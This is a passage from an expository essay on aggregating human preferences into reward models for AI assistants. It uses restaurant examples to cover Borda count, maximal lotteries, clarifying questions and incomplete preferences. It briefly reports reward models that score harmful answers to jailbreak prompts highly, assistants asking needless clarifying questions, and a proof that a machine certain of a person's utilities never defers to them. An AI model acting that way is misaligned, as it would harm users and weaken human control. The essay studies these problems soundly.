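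Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure of unanimity with a one-person example, restated here with restaurants. Suppose someone values convenience at 0.5 a point and food at 1 a point. Restaurant B is the baseline, A is 1 point more convenient, and C is 0.1 points less convenient but its food is 0.1 points better. The person values A at 0.5, C at 0.05 and B at 0. Suppose also that the squares of the two learned weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in convenience, so the best fit gives convenience a weight of about 0.998 and food only 0.06. C then scores about −0.09 and falls below B, although the only person involved prefers C. With several people, their disagreements limit the weights in a similar way, even without the rule about squares.

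Ge and colleagues first tried a loss that uses only which response the majority preferred in each pair. This restores majority consistency but not unanimity, and they prove that no method based on majorities alone can guarantee unanimity for such scores. They then designed a method that meets both requirements. It counts how many other responses each response beats by a majority. It gives first place to the response with the highest count among those that some weighted sum could rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, then fills the remaining places in the same way. The calculation is feasible, but it requires the majority preference and any unanimous preference for each pair, which a developer would have to estimate from samples. The method also guarantees only the order of the responses, while training usually depends on the gaps between their scores as well.

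A reward model that could score every response independently would rank responses by Borda count, so it would never violate unanimity. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. They build a special dataset for each size of model, so their proofs don't show how often large reward models violate unanimity in practice.

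Changing the data can help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and all differences have the same length, weighted-sum scores respect every unanimous preference, though they can still contradict the majority. No real dataset meets these conditions, but the result suggests correcting for comparisons that are too common or too large. These corrections help most with merged annotators. They would also keep the six guests from ending up at one restaurant when all six prefer another. For users served one at a time, they prevent only mistakes that every user would object to.

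### Lotteries instead of rankings

Another way around Arrow's theorem is to stop ranking the responses. A maximal lottery gives each response a probability, chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average in a vote. In the example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against B, it gains an average of 1 × 3/11 votes from picking A and loses 3 × 1/11 from picking C, so it ties. It also ties with A and C.

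An assistant can learn such a lottery without any scores. In Nash learning, a model receives two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, in some cases by comparing vectors. Two copies of the assistant then play a game in which each tries to write the response people would prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the game's solution is the maximal lottery. In their colour experiments, a method of this family answered "blue" almost every time, with or without green. When preferences formed a cycle, it answered each colour about a third of the time.

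Liu and colleagues present this as a way of preserving minority preferences. By their theorem, though, if there are no ties, the solution mixes responses only when no response beats all the others by a majority. If one does, even by 51% to 49%, the assistant writes that response every time. In the grant example, 80% of students prefer replies that leave the grant out, so Nash learning would leave it out. A lottery helps when merging annotators' preferences produces conflicting majorities. It can also be fair to guests who dine together every week, as with the earlier coin toss between Italian and Thai food. But it offers little to a user served alone, who would sometimes get a response that other people prefer.

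### A separate score for each user

A system that serves users one at a time needs separate scores for each user. These can come from a reward model for each person or from a shared one that receives facts about the user. Either way, the reward model still has to learn what each user wants.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, warns against treating this as the same task as representing a population. If one of two equally large groups chooses an option 80% of the time and the other 20%, a model that swaps the groups correctly predicts 50% overall but is wrong by 60 points about each group. Conversely, predicting one user's preferences well doesn't show that a model represents the range of opinion in a country.

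Mishra also uses another theorem by Amartya Sen to argue for narrower models, each aligned with a specific group of users. Sen showed that letting people decide their own private matters can conflict with unanimity. The rankings in Mishra's example, about whether a chatbot should call a political party fascist, don't conflict, but those of two diners can. Suppose Vera and Sam are at a restaurant with one steak left. Vera, a vegetarian, would most like nobody to eat it, but would rather eat it herself than have Sam eat it. Sam would most like Vera to eat it, would next like to eat it himself, and would least like it to go to waste.

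If Vera decides what Vera eats, "nobody" beats "Vera", and if Sam decides what Sam eats, "Sam" beats "nobody". But both prefer "Vera" to "Sam", which completes a cycle. Mishra concludes that training one model on everyone's feedback can't respect all users' private preferences. The steak example produces a cycle only because each diner cares what the other eats. Someone who just wants short answers has no such conflict with other users, so a separate score for each user is enough.

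### One reply for several people

With separate scores, the assistant can know how each of the six guests rates every restaurant. It still has to book a single restaurant, so it needs a rule for combining each restaurant's six scores, and different rules favour different guests.

Sometimes a response doesn't have to choose between people's intentions. Conitzer and colleagues point to voting rules that select several winners, which one response could list. For the dinner, this would be a shortlist with something for each guest, and on a contested public question, an overview of the main positions. A shortlist is a good reply, and a single score can rank it first, but someone still has to choose a restaurant from it.

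Voting helps even less when a company and a user disagree. Suppose the restaurant chain ranks its own branch first, a partner's restaurant second and a rival's third, and the user ranks them in the opposite order. Each option gets 2 points under the Borda count, and every majority vote is a tie. Someone has to decide whose wishes count for more and in which matters, because the two rankings don't determine that.

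Training data can determine by accident whose intentions count. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The two criteria roughly represent a user who wants an answer and a company that doesn't want to provide it. The researchers trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

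| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. It didn't receive the instruction each annotator was following, so it had no information about when harmlessness should take priority. Collecting more harmlessness comparisons would presumably lower the 25%, so the balance between company and user depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected.

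## Intentions the assistant only partly knows

A restaurant chain and its customer can want different things even when the assistant understands both. A different problem arises when a single user has a definite intention but the assistant knows only part of it. Suppose the user asks for "somewhere special" for the six guests. The user knows what they mean, but the words fit both a quiet restaurant where everyone can talk and a lively one with music.

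### The average over intentions

The natural score for a reply y to a prompt x is the average that Pitis and colleagues defined, which weights its value under each intention i by the probability of that intention:

expected score of y = Σ p(i given x) × u(i, y)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user forgot to mention a guest's peanut allergy.

| Booking | No allergy (90%) | Allergy (10%) | Expected score |
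|---|---|---|---|
| satay restaurant | 1 | −3 | 0.6 |
| pizzeria | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The pizzeria is a safe, middling choice, while the satay restaurant could lead to either an excellent evening or a trip to hospital, yet both get the same score.

If these values are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the tie is correct, because the −3 already reflects how bad the hospital would be. But the tied scores leave out two differences that matter in practice. First, if the true chance of an allergy is 20%, the satay restaurant's expected score falls to 0.2, while the pizzeria's stays at 0.6. Second, under the original probability, an assistant that can ask about allergies can book the satay restaurant when there are none and the pizzeria otherwise, for an average of 0.96. Asking is then worth 0.36, minus the trouble it causes. If both options were worth 0.6 with or without an allergy, the scores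 would be the same but asking would be worth nothing.

Ordinary reward training wouldn't produce the tie. If each annotator imagines one of the two situations and picks the better booking for it, 90% pick the satay restaurant, and the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln 9, or about 2.2, higher. As with the college grant, the votes don't record how much is at stake for the minority.

### Learning a spread of values

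Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that reward training follows the Borda count, also proposed a partial remedy called distributional preference learning. The reward model outputs a distribution of possible values for each response instead of a single number. The distribution is meant to show how the value varies with information the model can't see, such as the user's intention or the annotator's instructions. This variation doesn't come from a shortage of data, so the distribution can stay wide however many comparisons the developer collects.

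In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs an average μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a bell curve. The predicted chance that people prefer A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the prediction is 92%. If both are 2, it is 64%. Training adjusts the averages and standard deviations together to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

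The categorical version assigns a probability to each value in a fixed, evenly spaced list. It predicts how often A is chosen by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs of values in which A's is higher, plus half the probability of ties. This version can describe lopsided gambles. The satay restaurant has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so a bell curve with those figures would predict an even split against the pizzeria. The categorical version can put 90% of the probability on 1 and the rest on −3, and so correctly predict that the satay restaurant is chosen 90% of the time.

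Neither version can learn from that one pair that the bad outcome is worth −3 rather than 0.5, because both values are below 0.6 and lead to the same votes. Comparisons with other bad restaurants would only help to rank it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons can't in general recover average values, and their proof applies to these models too.

The first test of the method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number. From 0.8 up, the value was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average still equalled the number. The method correctly learned wide distributions only for the options above 0.8.

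The larger test used Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in value explained by the response itself rather than by hidden circumstances. In the mean-and-variance version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. In the categorical version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

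Both versions therefore detected the mixture without labels. But 0.53 is the value for mixed data in one version and for unmixed data in the other, so no value is a warning sign by itself. A developer would need a purer dataset for comparison, and building one would require knowing what was hidden.

Detecting a mixture is also different from dealing with it. Siththaranjan and colleagues repeated their earlier test of safe and unsafe responses with the new models. They scored each response in two ways, by the average of its distribution and by the first percentile, the value that only 1% of the distribution lies below. Scoring by the first percentile is risk-averse because it reflects nearly the worst case for a response.

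| Reward model trained on mixed data | Prefers the unsafe response | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| mean-and-variance, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| mean-and-variance, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| categorical, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| categorical, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without risk aversion, both versions did worse than the ordinary model. The distribution helped only when the researchers used its lower end, where a helpful but harmful response scores badly. They tested reward models, not assistants trained with them.

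The first percentile also summarises the distribution in a single number, so the optimiser would still receive one score per response. But that score doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are if their combined probability is below 1%. If the chance of an allergy were 0.5%, the satay restaurant's first percentile would be 1, higher than the pizzeria's 0.6, even if the reaction were fatal.

### What a question is worth

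The assistant could also ask. Suppose the user who wants "somewhere special" is equally likely to mean quiet or lively. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A restaurant with a bar in front and a calm back room is worth 0.6 either way. If the assistant asks and then books correctly, the result is worth 0.9, because the inconvenience of the extra message subtracts 0.1.

| Reply | Score if only this reply counts | Score if the next turn counts |
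|---|---|---|
| guess quiet, or guess lively | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hedge with the mixed restaurant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ask "quiet or lively?" | near 0 | 0.9 |

Asking a question doesn't book a table, so it ranks last if the score covers only the immediate result. Suppose the two guesses, the hedge and the question are equally likely before training, and the weight β of the drift penalty is 0.1. If the score also counts the next turn, the ideal trained assistant asks the question 92% of the time. If it doesn't and the question scores 0, the assistant asks about once in 700 replies.

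Asking isn't always best, even when the next turn counts. If the user is more than 90% likely to mean quiet, guessing "quiet" is better than asking. The hedge is better if asking a question reduces the value to the user by more than 0.4.

The idea of choosing between acting and asking this way is older than language models. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trace it to a 2000 paper by Tim Paek and Eric Horvitz, who kept a probability for each intention and picked the option with the highest expected utility. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the same comparison to language models in settings from casual games to medical diagnosis. They criticise some earlier methods for relying on confidence thresholds that need tuning for each task, and others for ignoring differences in the stakes. An assistant should ask if it has a 10% doubt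 about an allergy, but it probably doesn't need to ask if it has a 50% doubt about which of two similar pizzerias the user prefers.

A question can have an informative answer that doesn't help the assistant decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive would help with the choice, while asking which airline they like would only reveal something about the user.

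Sometimes the user can correct a mistake afterwards. If bookings are free to cancel, the assistant can book the quiet restaurant and see whether the user objects. Half the time the booking is right and has a value of 1. The other half, the user has to correct it, which lowers the value by 0.1 to 0.9. The average is 0.95, which is better than asking. If a wrong booking also loses a deposit worth 0.2, the average drops to 0.85 and asking is better.

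*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that makes this calculation. It simulates the user's likely answers to a question and likely corrections to an action, then asks or acts, depending on which has the higher net expected value. In one experiment on ambiguous factual questions, allowing corrections reduced the total number of clarifying questions and corrections with REVOIR but increased it with every other method. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR cooked for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and satisfied 56% to 59% of them when given examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. All the users were simulated, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

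### Scoring the rest of the conversation

REVOIR calculates the value of a question while it is talking to the user. A developer can also build that value into the training score. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define a multiturn-aware reward for a reply m, given the conversation so far h and the user's goal g:

reward(m given h, g) = average of R(h, m and the turns that follow, given g)

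To estimate the average, a second language model plays a user with goal g and continues the conversation for a few turns. R is one number for the whole conversation, equal to task success plus a language model's rating of how engaging it was, minus a penalty for length.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words but doesn't say how it should split them. One reply immediately writes the program, including steps the user didn't request, while the other asks about the details. The score for immediate helpfulness is higher for the first reply, but the multiturn-aware reward is much higher for the second when the simulation runs for two or three further turns.

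Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The trained model solved 16.5% of maths problems, up from 12.5% for the prompted model, and passed 13% of coding tests, up from 11%. It scored 36.8 on a 100-point scale of similarity to a target document, up from 35.0. They report an average improvement of 18.5%, but this is relative to low starting points.

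A study with 201 people is better evidence, because the users were real. Each wrote a document with one of three assistants. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model. Some users of the trained model complained that it asked for information they had already given.

Training also made the model ask for clarification more often on a dataset it hadn't trained on. It did so for about 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% before training and 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it also asked needlessly on 28% of the clear questions, up from about 10%.

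The goal g stays the same for the whole conversation. Wu and colleagues want their simulated users to resemble people whose needs evolve, but R compares the result with one reference solution, so the formula can't represent a user who changes their mind halfway.

An earlier method gets a similar effect from comparisons. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi simulate users who interpret a request differently. These users judge a clarifying question by the answer they get after replying to it. If five of ten users mean quiet and five mean lively, a guess satisfies five and a question satisfies all ten, so the method prefers the question. If all ten mean quiet, a correct guess also satisfies all ten, and the method breaks the tie in favour of the direct answer.

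### How rarely models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. All the models were at least a year old at the time. Most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but no model requested clarification more than about 5% of the time when simply asked the question. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made these requests even rarer.

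"Knowing" may be too strong a word here. Most of the models were better at recognising ambiguous questions than clear ones, which may partly reflect a tendency to call questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards direct answers. The table above makes that plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it.

Newer models ask more often in some settings, though the rate varies widely between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each for 100 sessions on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never.

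The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses, which are programs that manage a model's context and connect it to tools. They gave the agents 48 tasks, in complete versions and in versions where the goal, the context or a constraint was vague or missing. On the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Because the same models ran in all four, training alone can't explain how rarely agents ask.

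Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions but only 12.5% with the goal missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's results on the complete task. This raised success with missing goals to 36.6%. When constraints were missing instead, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but every finished run broke a rule they hadn't been told about. The same replacement raised success only from 0% to 3.2%. This is a harsh test, since an agent has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect.

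More questions wouldn't necessarily help, because models also ask at the wrong times. Khebour and Krishnaswamy tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, as a shopping assistant that had to work out which item a customer meant. A correct answer added 1 point, a wrong one subtracted 1, and each question subtracted 0.1. Without training, the model asked no questions in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases but asked at least one in 51.9% of the clear ones, often whether to add an item to the cart. It averaged 0.486 points, less than the 0.584 for never asking.

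### Training models to ask

With explicit payoffs, the same shopping assistant learned quickly. Khebour and Krishnaswamy froze the language model and trained a small component to choose between its proposed question and its proposed answer. The average rose to 0.940 points, and nearly all decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item was possible. This rule follows from the payoffs, because guessing between two items earns 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the item leads to 0.9. The task was easier than real shopping because the model received a list of the possible items. Imitating a program that knew the right answers did almost as well, at 0.938.

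Rewarding only the final result may not teach a model to ask for clarification if it never tries asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, started from a model that had learned to answer questions about financial tables and never asked for clarification. They added a bonus of 0.3 when the model asked for clarification of an ambiguous question, and a penalty of 0.3 when it failed to do so or asked about a clear question. They also rewarded the model according to how much the user's reply helped to predict the correct answer.

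The trained model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from none, and its score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.581 to 0.795. Without the bonus and penalties, it asked for clarification on far fewer of the ambiguous questions. With them, it also asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions. Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of its requests for clarification were about clear questions.

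The CLEAT method of Huang, Zhang and colleagues rewards a question only for improving the assistant's results. From the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden goal, the assistant continues several times as it normally would and several times after asking the question. The question's value is the difference between the average results of the two sets. On a travel-planning test, a small model trained this way scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 42.3% for ordinary training on final results.

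The user must also be able to answer a question for it to be useful. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from software bug reports, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a small model to ask for details that affect success and that a typical user could supply, such as an error message rather than a program's internal state. The agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with this model's questions, about as many as with questions from the much larger GPT-5. The small model averaged 3.0 questions per task, and GPT-5 averaged 5.1.

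### When one number is enough

These methods support the claim that one number per reply is enough when a user has a fixed but hidden intention, provided that the number is the expected value of the rest of the conversation. If the user's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every complete conversation has a utility under each intention. Averaging over the intentions and the ways the conversation could continue gives each reply one number, and the reply with the highest number is the best on average. For "somewhere special", ranking replies by this number correctly puts the question above the hedge and the hedge above a guess.

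The argument is sound, but the number for a given reply can change as the assistant learns. If the assistant asks "quiet or lively?", ignores the answer and books at random, the question is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, less than the hedge. Once the assistant has learned to use the answer, the same question to the same user is worth 0.9. Huang, Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in training. When they kept training the assistant but stopped updating their estimates of the value of questions, average results fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

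The number also depends on a penalty for taking up the user's time, measured in the same unit as success at the task. The penalty was 0.1 per question in the shopping game and 0.0005 in REVOIR's kitchen. Someone has to choose this value, and busy and patient users would choose different ones.

Finally, the average is enough for choosing a reply but not for learning from the user's answer. Before the user answers, the quiet restaurant scores 0.5. Afterwards it should score 1 or 0, but the 0.5 doesn't determine which. A reward model can calculate the new score from the longer conversation, but only if it still represents how well each booking fits each intention. The assistant needs the same information to come up with the question. One number per response can therefore be enough for the optimiser, even though the reward model and the assistant need to represent more.

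### Where the probabilities come from

All these averages need a probability for each intention. In principle, Bayes' rule provides it. The rule multiplies how common each intention is among users by how likely someone with that intention is to write this message, then scales the results to sum to one. If half of users who book for six want somewhere quiet, the other half want somewhere lively, and the first group says "somewhere special" twice as often as the second, then a user who says it has a two-thirds probability of wanting quiet.

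Nobody has a reliable table of how common each intention is or how people phrase it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this, and have a language model propose a handful of possible intentions and rate how well each one fits the conversation. They considered using the probabilities the model assigns to the text, but typos and length often distort those. Their approach gives sensible results in tests, but the probabilities are still a language model's judgments, and an intention it doesn't propose gets a probability of zero. More computation doesn't reliably help a model identify what it is missing. When ordinary reasoning models had more time to reason, they generally asked fewer questions, apparently because they spent the time improving their answers.

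Simulated training conversations contain the probabilities implicitly. CollabLLM's simulated users have goals drawn from online articles, coding exercises and maths problems, so the assistant learns which intentions are common in that collection. The distributions in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment similarly reflect the half-and-half split of a dataset, not how often real users make harmful requests.

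An assistant can learn not to ask questions if the simulated users it trains on differ from real users in what they tend to want. Suppose 95% of the simulated users who want "somewhere special" mean quiet. Guessing "quiet" then scores 0.95 on average and asking scores 0.9, so training favours the guess. If real users are evenly divided, the same guess scores only 0.5. The assistant would also get few chances to discover the mistake, since it has learned not to ask the question that would reveal it.

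Asking more often would correct some of these errors, as long as the user has an answer. A user who replies "I hadn't thought about it" to "quiet or lively?" may have no hidden intention for the probabilities to describe.

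## Choices the user has not settled

Suppose the user who asked for "somewhere special" looks at both restaurants and finds that neither is better. The quiet one is good for conversation and the lively one has more atmosphere, but the user hasn't decided how much each matters for this dinner, so there is no ranking for the assistant to discover.

This differs from indifference, because someone who considers the two evenings exactly as good will let any small bonus, such as a free dessert, decide. It also differs from ignorance, since the user may know everything about both restaurants. Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. The choice would still be hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how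 his mother would fare.

### The small-improvement argument

A standard test for such cases is to improve one option slightly. Suppose three things are true of the user:

1. They rank neither restaurant above the other.
2. They prefer the quiet restaurant with a free dessert to the quiet restaurant without one.
3. They still don't rank the quiet restaurant with the dessert above the lively one.

No scores fit all three statements. If the two restaurants have different scores, one ranks above the other, which contradicts statement 1. If both score 2, the dessert has to raise the quiet restaurant's score, say to 2.1. The quiet restaurant with dessert then ranks above the lively restaurant, which contradicts statement 3. The user's ranking isn't complete, and numbers can only represent complete rankings.

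Training can turn this small error into a large one. When the drift penalty is light, even a gap of 0.1 makes the assistant recommend the higher-scoring restaurant almost every time. The assistant then chooses a restaurant because of the dessert, although the user had left that choice open.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example is Joseph Raz's, from 1986. Someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

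*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* applies the point to the reward hypothesis. There may be no common scale for comparing a walk on the beach with a breakfast, but a reward function has to give each a number. The paper recommends that researchers keep using rewards while staying open to other ways of describing goals.

### Rival explanations

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that this follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. She has proposed a fourth, parity. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are too different to be exactly equal, but it still makes sense to compare them.

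To support this, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang argues that such small steps can't make the difference between comparable and incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is vague and that the argument relies on this vagueness. The argument resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never destroys a heap of sand, although removing all of them does.

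Others, including the philosopher John Broome, attribute the whole problem to vagueness. They argue that "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. It may be neither true nor false that the quiet restaurant with dessert is better than the lively one, so the argument can't assume that it isn't better. Nicolas Espinoza makes this objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008). Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability, but his proof relies on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples.

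The simplest objection is that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the person can't tell which. Wang calls this a minority position and offers Sartre's student as a counterexample. A defender could reply that the student may know all the consequences without knowing how much each one matters.

Most of this dispute is about which option is really better, which matters less for scoring the user's intention. Even if the lively restaurant is better by some standard, a user who ranks neither restaurant above the other has no preference for a score to represent. A single number would be right only if the user has a preference they haven't recognised yet. The assistant could then average over the possible preferences, as it does for any hidden intention.

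### Several utility functions instead of one

Giving each restaurant a range of values instead of a single number can leave neither one better, but it can also fail to count a small improvement. Suppose the quiet restaurant gets 4 to 8, the lively one gets 5 to 7, and one option is better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Neither restaurant is then better, as required. But if the dessert moves the quiet restaurant's range to 4.5 to 8.5, the new range still overlaps the old one, so the dessert no longer counts as an improvement. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang proves mathematically that ranges of this kind are incompatible with parity.

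A set of utility functions works better. Each function is a complete way of weighing up the evening, and one option is better than another only if every function scores it higher. Here, the first function gives more weight to conversation and the second to atmosphere.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| quiet restaurant | 8 | 4 |
| quiet restaurant with dessert | 8.5 | 4.5 |
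| lively restaurant | 5 | 7 |

Both functions give a higher value with the dessert, so adding it is an improvement. They rank the quiet and lively restaurants differently, with or without the dessert, so that choice remains unsettled. A large enough improvement would settle it. For example, if a pianist raised the quiet restaurant's values to 9 and 7.5, both functions would rank it above the lively one.

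Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without completeness, which he considered perhaps the most questionable of their axioms. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) withdrew one theorem as stated and proved it under stronger conditions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, then proved a general result. If preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

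p is at least as good as q exactly when E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

where E[u(p)] is the expected utility of gamble p. The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones. Dubra and colleagues also show that the set is unique in a precise sense, though some additions make no difference. For example, adding the average of the two functions in the table would change nothing, because the average favours an option whenever both functions do.

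This rule also answers a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss decides where the guests eat. Under the first plan, heads means the quiet restaurant and tails the lively one, with free dessert at either. The second plan swaps the restaurants and has no dessert. However the coin lands, the first plan's result isn't better than the second's, because a dessert doesn't settle the choice between the restaurants. But both plans give each restaurant the same chance, and the first adds a dessert. If the dessert is worth 0.5 on each function, the first plan averages 7 and 6, compared with 6.5 and 5.5 for the second. The first plan scores higher on both functions, and Hare also favours it, advising people to "take the sugar".

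A single score can agree with every ranking the user has. For example, adding the two columns gives 12 for the quiet restaurant, 13 for the same restaurant with dessert and 12 for the lively one. But the total also ranks the quiet restaurant with dessert above the lively one, which the user does not. Doubling the weight of the second column reverses that ranking, giving 17.5 for the quiet restaurant with dessert and 19 for the lively one.

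### What forced choices hide

Annotators usually have to say which response is better. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) work out what happens when someone with two utility functions has to make such a choice. They assume the person combines the functions using a weight that varies slightly from one choice to the next.

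Suppose the weight on the first function averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The quiet restaurant beats the lively one whenever the weight is above 0.5, which is half the time. The quiet restaurant with the dessert beats the lively one whenever the weight is above about 0.42, which is 80% of the time. The quiet restaurant with the dessert always beats the quiet restaurant without it.

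A reward model represents this person as having one utility function and making random mistakes, especially when the person's two actual utility functions conflict. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that forced choices can make a fully rational person appear irrational and that current methods of collecting preference data are therefore flawed from the start.

In principle, the cycle test would detect a problem here, because no single set of scores predicts win rates of 100%, 50% and 80% for these three pairs. But annotators rarely compare all three. The same percentages could also come from an indifferent user who sometimes overlooks the dessert when the restaurants differ in other ways.

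Misreading the person in this way can affect whether a machine accepts human control. In an assistance game, a machine learns what a person wants from their choices and tries to do it. It can act, do nothing or let the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues prove that letting the person decide is never the machine's best option if the person makes random mistakes and the machine is certain of the person's utilities. The machine would treat a rational person the same way if their forced choices looked random. If a rational person can instead report that two options are incomparable, no other action is better than letting them decide.

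Benavoli and colleagues also show how a machine could learn several functions. In a simulation, a person could keep more than one option from each set. From 100 such choices, their model recovered two hidden utility functions, up to changes that preserve their order. (The "non-Archimedean utilities" in the title are a form of lexical priority, which the paper recommends for shutdown commands.)

Wang doubts that this would work with ordinary annotators, because it takes careful thought to distinguish "I can't rank these" from "these are equal" and "I'm not sure". A tie button would merge all three. Choices alone are also ambiguous, since someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed the preference while deciding.

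### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Wang also argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices. An agent that combines its objectives into one number always scores one option higher or finds a tie. Another common method, Pareto optimisation, removes an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. This keeps both restaurants, but it would also keep one that gives everyone food poisoning if it were a minute closer than the others. An even split in an agent's probabilities isn't a reliable sign of a hard choice either, since uncertainty and exact equality can both produce an even split.

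As a remedy, Wang suggests a panel of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. If they all score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent, and if their rankings differ, the choice is hard. The panel is in effect a set of utility functions limited to reasonable weightings, and under all of them the agent would reject the restaurant with food poisoning. Wang offers the panel as a concept and doesn't test it. Someone would have to decide which weightings are reasonable, and if the range is too narrow, a dessert will again be enough to settle the choice.

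The argument is weaker for language models, which can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang accepts this but regards it as predicting text, not weighing the options. That may be true, but a user who wants help with a decision could find the explanation useful.

### When principles conflict

Options can also be hard to rank because several firm principles conflict. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from proofs in population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. Making a small population of very happy people slightly happier while adding many people whose lives are barely worth living shouldn't make things worse. Then sharing welfare equally shouldn't make things worse either. But the result is a huge population in which everyone's life is barely worth living, which most people consider worse than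 the original.

These judgements form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking can be consistent with them all. Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons open, and proves that at least two must stay open. If only one were open, transitivity would determine it from the others.

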